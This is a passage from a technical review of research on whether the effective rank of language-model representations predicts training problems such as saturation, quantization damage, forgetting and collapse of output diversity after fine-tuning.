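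Yang, Dai and colleagues hypothesized that natural language has a very high rank in this sense. To test how much the limit matters in practice, Godey and colleagues froze several trained models and fitted new unembedding matrices of restricted rank to their hidden states. Perplexity got noticeably worse once the rank fell below about 1,000, regardless of model size. Small models often have fewer than 1,000 hidden dimensions, so this limit could hold them back. But it doesn't explain why they would get worse later in training, since the hidden dimension stays fixed.

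The limit is also weaker than it first appears. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) proves that two dimensions are enough to give the most likely token its correct probability in every context, to any precision. The tokens' output vectors can be placed at different points on a circle, so that a hidden state pointing at one of them gives that token the highest score. When the hidden state has length zero, all $V$ tokens have probability $1/V$, and as it grows longer, the chosen token's probability approaches 1. The most likely token always has a true probability of at least $1/V$, so some length matches it. Errors remain only in how the model divides the rest of the probability among the other tokens.

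Godey and Artzi argue that the bottleneck mainly slows learning. They trained eight models of about 2 billion parameters with the same transformer layers but restricted the rank of the unembedding matrix to values from 32 to 4,096. The loss improved with every increase in rank. The rank-4,096 model needed 700 million tokens to match the loss that the rank-32 model reached after 11 billion. They attribute this to the unembedding matrix blocking 95 to 99 per cent of the gradient's norm as the training signal passes back through it.

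Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, points out that restricting the matrix's rank changes the model's predictions as well as the backward signal. Murugan separated the two effects in a very small model with 2.26 million parameters. Halving the rank of the backward signal alone raised the loss by 0.06, while halving the rank of the whole matrix raised it by 0.18, so the backward signal accounted for about a third of the increase in this model. Measurements of how much gradient survived did not reliably predict how well training went.

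All these experiments restrict rank from the start. They are good evidence that a narrow output layer reduces performance, but a developer knows a model's width before training and doesn't need to monitor it. A fall in effective rank within a fixed width is a different change and has to be tested separately.

### 108 models with varied training

Kulkarni and colleagues provide the most systematic test so far. They trained 108 models on the Pile, following the design of the openly documented language model OLMo. The models had between 4 and 75 million parameters, not counting embeddings, and hidden dimensions from 64 to 768. All of them were thus narrower than the 1,000 dimensions below which the bottleneck should hurt. The training varied in several ways:

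- between 8 and 128 billion tokens
- batch sizes from 32 to 512 (the number of text sequences behind each update)
- weight decay of 0.01, 0.1 or 0.5 (how strongly each update also shrinks the weights towards zero)
- learning rates from a tenth to a hundred times the recommended value
- a final learning rate of 0, 1 or 10 per cent of the peak

Effective rank is expressed here as a percentage of its maximum. Models with a higher effective rank in the unembedding matrix generally had a lower loss on the Pile, but there were large exceptions. The rank ranged from 40 to 80 per cent among 28-million-parameter models with a loss near 5, and from 10 to 80 per cent among 4-million-parameter models with a loss near 6.5. The worst models were those trained with very high learning rates, and they did not have the lowest rank.

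The table shows the correlation between effective rank and loss for several tests. A negative value means higher rank went with lower loss. The last column gives the correlation after controlling for the training settings.

| Test | Correlation | After controls |
|---|---|---|
| Text from the Pile | −0.70 | −0.26 |
| Program code, as unfamiliar text | −0.67 | −0.22 |
| Text from the Pile, after quantization | −0.69 | −0.28 |
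| Python code, after fine-tuning on it | −0.63 | −0.20 |
| Mathematical text, after fine-tuning on it | −0.64 | −0.22 |
| Text from the Pile, after fine-tuning on Python | −0.59 | −0.17 |
| Text from the Pile, after fine-tuning on mathematics | −0.63 | −0.19 |

Adding effective rank to a statistical model that already included a network's size, computation and number of training tokens explained at most another 1.2 per cent of the variation in any of these losses, even though effective rank looks like a good predictor of all of them in the first column.

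Loss on the Pile predicted loss on unfamiliar text much better than rank did. The relationship between the two losses was close to linear, while models with very different ranks performed about equally well on unfamiliar text. Neither rank nor loss on the Pile reliably predicted fine-tuning results. Among models with at least 28 million parameters, better fine-tuning results went with lower rank somewhat more often than with higher rank.

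Results on forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during fine-tuning, also gave little support for using rank as a warning sign. After fine-tuning, models of the same size had similar losses on the Pile, regardless of their original rank. The models trained with the weakest weight decay had the lowest rank and tended to do best. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that a low-rank matrix keeps the most representative parts of what it has learned, but they did not test this.

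### How training settings create the correlation

Batch size and weight decay change effective rank and loss in different ways, so a correlation between the two can appear without either affecting the other. The results from varying one setting at a time were:

| Change in training | Effective rank | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | Rises | Falls at first, then rises |
| Stronger weight decay | Rises | Rises in the smallest models, often falls in larger ones |
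| Higher learning rate | Changes little | Changes strongly, depending on size |
| Higher final learning rate | Rises slightly | Rises |
| More training tokens | Rises | Falls |

Only the last row consistently shows the pattern that the hypothesis predicts, but Kulkarni and colleagues gave these models the same number of updates, so those that saw more tokens also had larger batches. Because larger batches raise rank and more text lowers the loss, high-rank models would look better even if rank were irrelevant.

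When the number of tokens is fixed, larger batches mean fewer updates. With sequences of 2,048 tokens, a model trained on 8 billion tokens gets about 122,000 updates at a batch size of 32 but about 7,600 at a batch size of 512. This may explain why many models had both high rank and high loss. They were typically trained with large batches on few tokens, so perhaps their matrices kept a high rank partly because training changed them so little.

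Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that frequent tokens dominate the gradients of small batches and push many rows of the matrix in similar directions, an explanation similar to the rare-token account of anisotropy. Weight decay counteracts this uneven growth. But the 4- and 8-million-parameter models reached their lowest loss with weak weight decay, which also gave them the lowest rank, so raising weight decay to protect their rank would have made them worse.

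### Pythia-14M and a matched model

To test whether low rank causes saturation, Kulkarni and colleagues trained an OLMo model with the same configuration as the 14-million-parameter Pythia model. The only architectural difference was that the OLMo model ran the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer in sequence, while Pythia runs them in parallel. They trained a second version on only 8 billion tokens with a batch size of 32.

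| Model | Effective rank | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | Dropped abruptly | Loss rose |
| Matched OLMo-14M | Did not collapse | Loss did not rise |
| OLMo-14M, 8 billion tokens, small batches | Fell gradually to a much lower level | Loss did not rise |

The third model did not saturate despite its low rank, so low rank is not sufficient for saturation. It had nearly as many updates in which to saturate as Pythia-14M, about 122,000 compared with 143,000, although its batches were small and it was trained on only about 1/37 as many tokens. None of the other OLMo models saturated either, although the smallest was trained on up to 32,000 tokens per parameter.

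Kulkarni and colleagues also say that low rank isn't necessary for saturation, but the experiment doesn't establish this. Establishing it would require a model that saturated while its rank stayed high, but the only model that saturated was Pythia-14M, and its rank fell.

How fast rank falls may matter more than how low it gets. In Pythia-14M, rank dropped abruptly at about the same time as loss rose, while the OLMo model's gradual decline in rank did no visible harm. An alarm for sudden changes would have separated these two runs, but an alarm for low values would not. However, this rule was drawn from two runs after the fact. Even if such an alarm were reliable, it might give no earlier warning than the loss curve, given the timing in Pythia-14M.

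The cause of saturation is unknown. Kulkarni and colleagues suspect the parallel layers. They also found that the largest singular value of Pythia-14M's unembedding matrix was much higher than in their own models. Parallel layers cannot be the whole explanation, because the 410-million-parameter Pythia model also has them and its accuracy did not drop in most runs.

### Quantization of the smallest models

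Severe collapse consistently mattered in only one test, which was quantization. Quantization stores a trained model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, which changes every weight slightly. Among the 4-million-parameter models, the loss after quantization rose almost steadily as effective rank fell. The 28-million-parameter models showed the same trend with a few exceptions, and the 75-million-parameter models showed no consistent trend.

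The clearest cases were 4-million-parameter models trained with weak weight decay. They had extremely low rank but a good loss before quantization, then deteriorated severely afterwards. Rank was a useful warning sign in these models because the ordinary loss did not reveal the problem.

Weak weight decay may nevertheless cause both low rank and fragility under quantization. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, trained 160-million-parameter models with different settings and compared those with a similar loss before quantization. Models trained with stronger weight decay degraded less when quantized, and a higher learning rate helped even more. They suggest that some settings leave a model in a region where the loss rises steeply when the weights change. If weak weight decay is the common cause, low rank would still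 be a useful marker of fragility, but raising the rank directly might not help.

The learning-rate schedule also makes it hard to attribute quantization damage to the amount of training data. In *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024), quantization did more damage to models trained on more text. The smallest OLMo models seemed to fit this pattern, since the one trained on 128 billion tokens did worse after quantization than those trained on less. But in the experiments by Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues, models trained at a constant learning rate until a final decline suffered similar damage whether they were trained on 10 billion or 100 billion tokens. In the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3, the damage stayed roughly level for about 10 trillion tokens, then rose sharply when the learning rate fell.

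A developer can test for this failure directly by quantizing a checkpoint and measuring its loss, as Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues did for hundreds of checkpoints. To improve on this test, a rank measure would have to predict the damage earlier, and nobody has shown that it does.

### The hidden states of the same models

The results above concern the unembedding matrix, whose rank poorly predicts the rank of the last-token hidden states. Kulkarni and colleagues found that the hidden states' effective rank was higher than the matrix's and varied less between models. Strong weight decay raised the hidden states' rank.

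Higher hidden-state rank went with higher loss in every test, with raw correlations between 0.73 and 0.91, the opposite of the pattern for the unembedding matrix. Much of this probably reflects model size. After controlling for the training settings, the correlation fell from 0.77 to −0.05 on the Pile and from 0.83 to 0.17 on unfamiliar code.

Fine-tuning on Python was an exception. After the same controls, models with higher hidden-state rank tended to have lower loss. The correlation was −0.68, which is unlikely to be due to chance with 108 models. It was only −0.31 for mathematical text, so rank might help predict how well a model learns new material, but not equally well for all material.

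These measurements come from models that are tiny by current standards, and they cover only the last layer, so they could have missed a contraction in the middle of the network. Kulkarni and colleagues call their results observational because they did not change rank while holding everything else fixed. The hidden-state comparisons also use finished models. Even if a measure is a poor guide to which of two finished models is better, its changes during one model's training could still be informative.

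## Geometry tracked through pre-training and post-training

A language model's effective rank usually falls, rises and then falls again during pre-training, and the model keeps improving during the second fall. Li and colleagues found this by measuring it on the same texts at many public checkpoints from each training run. They studied OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and Pythia models with up to 12 billion.

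The measurements at each checkpoint use the last-layer hidden state of the final token in each of 15,000 web texts of up to 512 tokens. RankMe and α-ReQ are computed from the variances of these vectors. A fall in rank therefore means that the states for different texts have concentrated in fewer directions. It does not show whether the states of tokens within one text have done the same.

### Three phases of pre-training

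Li and colleagues divide pre-training into three phases:

1. A short, rapid contraction while the learning rate is still rising, which they call "warmup".
2. A long expansion, the "entropy-seeking" phase, in which effective rank grows two- to threefold.
3. A second contraction, the "compression-seeking" phase, in which the leading directions keep their variance and the others shrink.

The training loss fell almost steadily, so the loss curve shows none of these turning points. The phases appeared in both model families, in the middle layers as well as the last, and when the number and length of the texts varied. The largest OLMo-2 model may have gone through another expansion and contraction late in training.

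An alarm triggered by falling effective rank would therefore have gone off at least twice in a typical run, including runs that ended well. The third phase does not distinguish good runs from bad ones either. Li and colleagues observed the phases in Pythia models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, a range that includes small models that got worse late in training and large ones that kept improving.

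Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, found the same expansion and later contraction in four models with 254 million parameters each. They measured 15,000 texts in the same way. They do not report an initial contraction, but they saved checkpoints only every 2,000 steps and could have missed a short one.

Their four models also allow a direct comparison of rank and skill. Three first trained on artificial symbolic data (logical derivations, nested brackets, or procedures such as sorting), then all four trained on about 100 billion tokens of ordinary text. The model that started with logic ended with the most concentrated representations and the best results. It averaged 87.4 per cent accuracy on 17 simple language tasks, compared with 77.3 per cent for the model with no symbolic training. Cheng and colleagues kept only tasks on which at least one model with symbolic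 training reached 80 per cent, which may have favoured those models. But the logic model also beat the bracket model, which had the same perplexity and scored 80.3 per cent.

The logic model was also the most robust to pruning, which removes some of a network's weights to make it smaller. With about a third of its weights removed, it matched the unpruned model trained without symbolic data. This is the reverse of the result for the smallest OLMo-style models, where a low-rank unembedding matrix was associated with severe damage from quantization. The two results concern different vectors and different kinds of compression, so low rank is not a general indicator of how robust a model is.

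### Which abilities grew in each phase

To find out what the Pythia models learned in each phase, Li and colleagues first measured how closely the models followed the statistics of short phrases. They compared them with an "∞-gram" model, which predicts the next token by finding the longest run of preceding tokens that also appears in the training data and counting which tokens followed it there. For questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge dataset, 72 per cent of these matches were four tokens long or shorter. A language model that agrees closely with the ∞-gram model is therefore relying largely on short phrases, or has at least learned their statistics well.

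They also tested the models on TriviaQA itself and on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions:

| Measure | During the expansion | During the second contraction |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the ∞-gram model | Rises and peaks near the end | Stays level or falls slightly |
| SciQ accuracy | Rises | Rises |
| TriviaQA accuracy | Rises little | Rises sharply |

Li and colleagues explain the TriviaQA result by the need to use long contexts. In their account, the model stores many short patterns during the expansion, then organizes its representation around dependencies between distant words during the contraction. The relevant context here is only as long as the question. Answering trivia questions also requires knowing many individual facts, which a model may need more training to learn. The timing fits both this simpler explanation and the idea that contraction helps.

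Across checkpoints, SciQ accuracy correlated negatively with RankMe in all six models tested, with coefficients between −0.62 and −0.89. These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because accuracy rose during both the expansion and the second contraction, so the overall correlation depends on how many checkpoints come from each phase. The reported p-values for the Pythia models also correspond to a calculation with about 20 independent checkpoints per model, although neighbouring checkpoints of one run are nearly the same model.

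Li and colleagues also found that after 1,000 training steps, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model continued all seven of their test prompts with repetitive text, such as a description of a sky that was "dark, dark, dark". After 920,000 steps, its continuations were mostly coherent. The early model had been trained on only about 5 billion of its roughly 4 trillion tokens, so its output would probably have been poor whatever its geometry.

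### A small model that reproduces the phases

Li and colleagues built a much simpler model to explain why rank might rise and then fall. It is linear and has two trainable parts, one that turns inputs into $d$ features and one that turns features into a score for each class. Let $F$ hold the features, with one row per training example, and let $W$ hold the output weights, with one column per class. The scores are then $FW$. If $A$ is the matrix of errors (predicted probabilities minus correct answers) and $\eta$ the learning rate, gradient descent changes the two parts by

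$$\dot F = -\eta A W^\top, \qquad \dot W = -\eta F^\top A.$$

These equations keep $F^\top F - WW^\top$ constant. If it starts at zero, $F$ and $W$ always have the same singular values, and each of these changes at the rate

$$\dot\sigma_i = \eta\, g_i\, \sigma_i,$$

where $g_i$ measures how much the loss would fall if the model used direction $i$ more. For the same $g_i$, a direction that is already twice as strong grows twice as fast. Frequent classes contribute more examples to the errors, so the model learns them first.

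This growth rule alone doesn't produce a contraction. If $g_i$ were equal for all directions, every singular value would grow by the same factor and the effective rank wouldn't change. The phases must come from differences in how the remaining errors affect growth in each direction.

In the simulation, the frequent classes separated first, while the features and output weights aligned along shared directions. The representation then expanded as the model grew more confident about the frequent classes. Finally, the rare classes separated. With more classes than dimensions, the model had no free directions for them, so it reused existing ones. The strongest direction grew faster than the next strongest, which lowered the effective rank.

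The contraction required both unequal class frequencies and a shortage of dimensions. When Li and colleagues removed either condition, the representation expanded and levelled off without contracting again. Language models meet both conditions.

In this simple model, the network learns rare classes during the second contraction, so the contraction is a sign of progress. It is uncertain whether the same thing happens in a transformer, because the calculation assumes that learning one example never changes the model's output for another, which Li and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic.

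### What the smaller directions contribute

The contraction in the third phase reduces the variance of many directions. To test whether the model still relies on them, Li and colleagues removed either the directions with the largest variance or all the others, then measured accuracy on SciQ. Each question has four options, so guessing would give about 0.25.

| Model | Unchanged | Only top 10 kept | Only top 50 kept | Top 10 removed | Top 50 removed |
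|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.838 | 0.225 | 0.318 | 0.849 | 0.835 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.896 | 0.202 | 0.327 | 0.893 | 0.906 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.953 | 0.199 | 0.326 | 0.943 | 0.954 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.970 | 0.155 | 0.308 | 0.966 | 0.970 |

With only the top ten directions, the models did no better than guessing. Without those ten, they did about as well as before. The information needed for these questions therefore lay mostly in directions with less variance.

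Li and colleagues conclude that a useful measure must account for the whole spectrum, as RankMe does. But the same result is a reason to distrust RankMe as a measure of lost information. In the earlier example of one direction with variance 100 and a hundred with variance 1, the effective rank is 20. Deleting the large direction would raise it to 100 but might not affect the model's answers. Similarly, a growing top direction could lower RankMe by as much without affecting the answers.

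The test also differs from training because it keeps ten directions and sets all the others to zero, whereas the contraction during pre-training makes them smaller relative to the largest. Later training can compensate for smaller values by increasing the weights that multiply them, but it cannot recover values set to zero.

### Supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning

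Li and colleagues then followed Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3.1, through three stages of post-training. Effective rank rose steadily during supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and direct preference optimization (DPO), then fell steadily during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

They suggest that DPO raises rank because its loss resembles contrastive learning. If $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the scores DPO assigns to the preferred and rejected answers, its loss for one pair is

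$$-\log \frac{e^{r_w}}{e^{r_w}+e^{r_l}},$$

which is a contrastive loss with a single negative example, the rejected answer. Contrastive training increases the rank of representations in vision models. The resemblance makes the explanation plausible, but Li and colleagues did not test it by changing the loss.

To see what the fall during RLVR meant for behaviour, they sampled 512 answers to each problem in a set from American mathematics competitions. After 2,400 steps of RLVR, the model solved more problems than before RLVR when given 16 attempts at each (pass@16), but fewer when given 256 (pass@256). Checkpoints from earlier in the RLVR stage also had a better pass@256 than the final one.

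The contraction thus accompanied a gain on one measure and a loss on another, and a developer could not have told from the falling rank which mattered more. Pass@256 is also an indirect measure of variety, since it counts correct answers and ignores how different they are. Li and colleagues did not measure the variety of outputs after each stage, which other researchers have done for Olmo 3. Nor did they compare effective rank with output entropy, which might have revealed the narrowing just as well.

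The rise in effective rank during SFT was not clearly a good sign either. Li and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-2 1B checkpoints from different points in pre-training on a collection of helpful and harmless conversations. Later checkpoints had a higher effective rank and did better on unseen examples from that collection, but worse on a different set of instructions. In a chat comparison judged by another language model, the win rate against versions trained on that second set fell from 14 per cent for earlier checkpoints to 9 per cent for later ones. Higher rank went with greater sensitivity to the choice of fine-tuning data, although the checkpoints also differed in how long they had trained.

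Li and colleagues describe their findings as "primarily correlational". They could not retrain such large models with different random seeds, so their error bars come from repeating the measurement on different subsets of text. The bars show that the measurement of a given model is stable, but not that another training run would behave the same way. The post-training result comes from a single sequence of stages. The method also takes considerable computation, since it needs about 10,000 texts per checkpoint and the computation grows with the square of the hidden dimension.

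### A study with the opposite result for fine-tuning

In *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models*, Liu and colleagues report that SFT lowers effective rank. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B in four stages and tested how well each checkpoint could still learn by giving it a small, fixed amount of training on a new task. A final "refresh" stage repeated some general instruction training. The table shows effective rank as a share of its maximum, and the last column shows the score after training on the new task.

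| Checkpoint | Score on current task | Effective rank | Output entropy | Score on new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.2 | 0.74 | 4.34 | 71.0 |
| General instructions | 62.8 | 0.71 | 4.12 | 69.4 |
| Mathematics | 67.5 | 0.66 | 3.88 | 66.8 |
| Program code | 66.9 | 0.63 | 3.74 | 64.9 |
| Safety and refusals | 70.1 | 0.58 | 3.21 | 60.7 |
| Refresh | not reported | 0.64 | 3.67 | 65.2 |

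If these numbers are reliable, falling effective rank is a useful warning sign. The model looked better on its current task while becoming worse at learning the next one, and its effective rank fell as its ability to learn declined. The refresh stage partly reversed both declines.

However, output entropy tracked the decline equally well. Across the six checkpoints, the score on the new task has a correlation above 0.99 with both effective rank and output entropy. With so few checkpoints and such similar curves, the data cannot show that rank adds any information beyond entropy. Liu and colleagues planned a regression to test whether their geometric measures predict future learning beyond current performance and validation loss, but they report no coefficients from it.

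The paper also reports little about uncertainty. It describes three random seeds for the core experiments, but the figures for this sequence are single numbers without intervals. It states that the score on the current task rises at every stage, although the score falls from 67.5 to 66.9 after the code stage. Much of the robustness section describes checks and how their results would be interpreted, without giving numerical results. These problems make the paper weak evidence, although it addresses the right question.

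Several differences could explain why the two studies disagree about SFT. Li and colleagues measured the final token of ordinary web texts. Liu and colleagues measured all tokens in 12,000 prompts with fixed answers, split equally among general instructions, mathematics, code, safety, long reasoning and factual text. Most of these categories match the kinds of data in their training stages, and their rank measurement includes tokens from within the same answer. Liu and colleagues also used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small low-rank additions. Specialized training might explain the later falls in rank, but rank also fell after the general instruction stage, which is the most like Tülu's SFT.

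The measured contraction of a single model's representations can depend on the choice of texts. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) tracked a language model while it learned to forecast time series. Effective rank fell moderately on time-series inputs but sharply on 10,000 Wikipedia passages. The paper interprets the sharper fall as the loss of directions specific to language. A monitor using only data from the new task would have missed most of this change, so a fixed set of texts from earlier tasks is probably better for detecting forgetting.

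It is also unclear how much rank would change for reasons unrelated to learning. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) tested this for the effective rank of weight matrices. Adding random noise of the same size as the actual post-training update to Qwen3-0.6B changed the effective rank by only 0.5 per cent, but cut accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 59.5 per cent to between 4 and 6 per cent. The real update changed the rank by 0.13 per cent and produced a working assistant. The rank of hidden states may respond differently, but a similar comparison would show whether the changes in Tülu are larger than those random updates would cause.

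### Contraction without loss of information

Effective rank can fall without any loss of information. Suppose a layer has two independent features, each with variance 1, so its effective rank is 2. If training divides the second feature by 10, its variance becomes 0.01 and the effective rank falls to about 1.06. If the next layer multiplies that feature by 10, the network's output is unchanged.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, prove a general version of this. Any invertible change to a layer's vectors leaves the network's function intact if the next layer undoes it, but it can greatly change the spread of variance. They therefore distinguish three things a network can do with information that post-training no longer rewards. It can erase the information, keep it but stop using it in decisions ("rerouting"), or keep using it while giving it less variance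 ("rescaling"). Effective rank can fall in any of the three cases.

The proof shows only what is possible. To study what happens in training, Li, Zheng and colleagues used small networks and artificial sequences generated by a process with two hidden variables. The post-training reward depended on only one of them. In many runs, post-training greatly reduced the share of variance devoted to the other variable, by up to a factor of about a thousand. Yet in transformers trained without weight decay, the part of that variable that helps predict the next token was always more than 90 per cent as recoverable after post-training as before.

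Whether the networks still used this information depended on the training method. After SFT, the information was 98 per cent as recoverable as before, but the networks' decisions responded only 15 per cent as strongly to the ignored variable. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model preserved this sensitivity. Without that penalty, the networks showed a form of mode collapse in which they converged on one token for each class of equally rewarded answers, regardless of the preceding sequence, although the internal distinctions survived.

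Only a stress test with strong weight decay over 50,000 steps almost completely erased information from the networks, and only information that neither the reward nor the next token depended on. In openly available language models, post-training also concentrated the variance of late layers in fewer directions, but Li, Zheng and colleagues could still read out the information they tested for.

These experiments suggest another reading of the Tülu results, in which RLVR left alternative solutions encoded in the model but made it much less likely to produce them. In that case, the same training would have lowered both rank and pass@256, and raising the rank would not necessarily bring the lost solutions back. Nobody has tested this directly on Tülu by checking whether its hidden states still distinguish the solutions it stopped finding.

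### Effective rank within reasoning traces

In *Beyond the Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured the hidden states of answers that a model generated during reinforcement learning, whereas the studies above measure fixed texts. They wanted to know whether a model must give up exploration (trying varied approaches) to get better at exploitation (using the approaches that work). Token-level measures such as output entropy suggest that it must.

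One study measures exploration by the effective rank of the hidden states within a response. It measures exploitation by the rank's "velocity", a smoothed rate of change as the response gets longer, and calls the rate at which velocity changes "acceleration". In its experiments, reinforcement learning increased velocity whether or not the model initially explored widely. High rank and high velocity sometimes accompanied wrong answers, while acceleration separated correct from incorrect reasoning more consistently.

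In *Semantic-Space Exploration and Exploitation in RLVR for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the published version of this work, Huang, Huang and colleagues report almost no correlation between rank and velocity. They conclude that a model can improve exploration and exploitation together. The lack of correlation supports this conclusion only if the two geometric measures capture exploration and exploitation. A quantity and its rate of change can also be uncorrelated for purely mathematical reasons. For example, a pendulum's position and velocity have zero correlation over a full swing, even though each determines how the other changes.

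Huang and colleagues also found that effective rank across a whole dataset of responses rose as validation scores improved. This rise and the fall that Li and colleagues observed during RLVR could both occur in one model if its states for ordinary web texts became more concentrated while the states for its own solutions spread out. The responses change from one checkpoint to the next, so a rise in rank may reflect different text instead of a different representation of the same text. Length also matters, because a longer response can occupy more directions.

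Their strongest evidence comes from using these measures in training. Their method, VERL, adds a bonus to the signal that determines how strongly reinforcement learning favours each response. The bonus is based on rank and velocity, and VERL uses acceleration to balance them. It improved both pass@1 and pass@k in models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. The largest gain was 21.4 percentage points, on questions from the 2024 Chinese university entrance examination. These gains suggest that hidden states contain a useful training signal, but they do not show that a fall in effective rank predicts failure, because VERL combines three measures and uses them throughout training, whether or not anything is going wrong.

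## Loss of output diversity after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning usually makes a language model's answers to the same prompt more alike. Effective rank and output diversity often don't change together from one training stage to the next, which is evidence against treating falling effective rank as a sign of this loss. For example, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raised effective rank in Tülu 3.1 but removed much of the output diversity in Olmo 3, a model of similar size.

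### Thirteen checkpoints of Olmo 3

The developers of Olmo 3 released the base model and a checkpoint after every stage of post-training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared 13 of these checkpoints, all with 7 billion parameters. Besides the base model, there were three lines:

- Think (three checkpoints) went through SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning examples generated by two other models, then DPO, then RLVR.
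- Instruct (three checkpoints) went through the same stages with data from more sources and without written-out reasoning.
- RL-Zero (six checkpoints) skipped SFT and DPO and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with various rewards.

Each checkpoint produced 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, which included summaries, programs, mathematics, stories and contested questions. Karouzos and colleagues removed the Think models' reasoning and compared only the final answers. A separate embedding model turned each answer into a vector, and semantic diversity was one minus the average cosine similarity between the vectors. The table shows how much each stage changed semantic diversity, in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

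| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Instruct figure for SFT is the net result of two rounds, because Instruct's SFT started from the Think checkpoint. That checkpoint had already lost 62 per cent, so the second round restored some diversity. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, because two related teacher models produce less varied text than many sources do. This is plausible, but the two datasets also differ in other ways, and each line is a single training run.

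Most of the RL-Zero models had changed little, which makes their result less impressive. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they scored between 50 and 61 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for the base model and 93 per cent for Think. One RL-Zero model with longer training on code is an exception. Its accuracy on HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, rose from below 20 per cent to about 66 per cent, while its answers to those exercises stayed as varied as the base model's.

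### Why wording and meaning can diverge

Karouzos and colleagues used three other measures, including lexical and logical diversity. Lexical diversity is the number of distinct sequences of one to five tokens in all 16 answers, divided by the number expected for that amount of text. Logical diversity uses a classifier to detect whether one answer implies or contradicts another. The score is near 0 if the answers all imply each other, near 1 if they are logically unrelated, and above 1 if contradictions outnumber implications.

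The fourth measure, the Vendi Score, estimates how many distinct answers there are in effect. For $K$ answers whose vectors have length one, let $G$ be the matrix of their cosine similarities and $\lambda_i$ the eigenvalues of $G/K$. Then

$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big).$$

This is the formula for effective rank with squared singular values and no centring, applied to answers instead of hidden states. Two answers with a cosine similarity of 0.8 give eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1, and so a Vendi Score of 1.38. Averaged over the tasks, the score for sixteen answers fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 in the final Think and Instruct models, which is below the score of 2 that two unrelated answers would get.

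The variety of words often rose while the variety of meanings fell. On story prompts, lexical diversity increased from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while semantic diversity dropped from 0.54 to 0.20. This can happen when a model tells the same story in different words. For example, "The old keeper finds a letter" and "An ageing man discovers an envelope" share almost no words but describe nearly the same event.

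Word variety in the stories may also have risen simply because post-training reduced repetition within each story. The lexical measure pools all 16 answers, so less repetition within each one would raise it even if the stories were no more different from one another. On GSM8K and both tasks that required writing programs, word variety fell.

The stories themselves improved, according to a language model judge that preferred those from the final Think and Instruct models to the base model's in about 97 per cent of comparisons. Losing diversity in exchange for better stories matters little to a user who wants one good story, but a lot to one who wants ten different ideas.

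### Fewer wrong answers or fewer kinds of right answer

Output diversity can fall simply because a model makes fewer mistakes. Suppose a base model solves a problem in 8 of 16 attempts, using two methods, and makes a different error in each of the other 8. If the fine-tuned model solves it in all 16 attempts and still uses both methods, total diversity has fallen but nothing useful has been lost. If it uses only one method, the range of correct answers has narrowed too.

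Karouzos and colleagues separated these effects by measuring semantic diversity among all answers and then among correct answers only. The share of the total fall in diversity that remains among correct answers is genuine narrowing. They put this share at 83.4 per cent on IFEval, which tests instructions with checkable requirements such as a word limit, and 38 per cent on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. It was between 57 and 64 per cent in mathematics and below 10 per cent on HumanEval.

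Their published averages for the final Think model give higher shares:

| Task | All answers, base → Think | Correct answers, base → Think | Genuine narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 → 0.196 | 0.333 → 0.187 | 95% |
| MBPP | 0.291 → 0.089 | 0.196 → 0.064 | 65% |

The two calculations may average over models or prompts differently. By both, most of the loss on IFEval is genuine. On MBPP, removing errors accounts for most of the loss by one calculation but not by the other. The comparison also requires at least two correct answers per prompt, so it includes a weak base model only on the problems that model can solve, which tend to be easier.

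Repeated sampling is less useful when a model's correct answers are less diverse. On a set of algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and the Think model with its reasoning switched off were both about 49 per cent accurate, but the RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse. Choosing the most common of 16 answers raised the RL-Zero model's accuracy by 15 points and the Think model's by 7.

Karouzos and colleagues switched off the reasoning to test whether its format was limiting diversity. They report that this restored diversity on no task, but their figures show semantic diversity in summaries rising on three datasets, from 0.16 to 0.32, from 0.09 to 0.22 and from 0.09 to 0.17. The summaries also became much worse, so errors may account for much of the increase. On most other tasks diversity barely changed or fell, which supports their view that the training data matter more than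 the format.

### Convergence in base models

Fine-tuning may partly reveal preferences that a model already had. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from the Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 models. After SFT, the average cosine similarity between answers was already above 0.7 for most prompts, and DPO and RLVR raised it only modestly.

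They then tested metaphor completion in models that had only been through pre-training. Llama 3.1 8B, the base model of Tülu 3 8B, completed "time is" with images as varied as a rubber band and a worm. When the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help.", as an assistant's reply might, 87 per cent of its completions compared time to a river.

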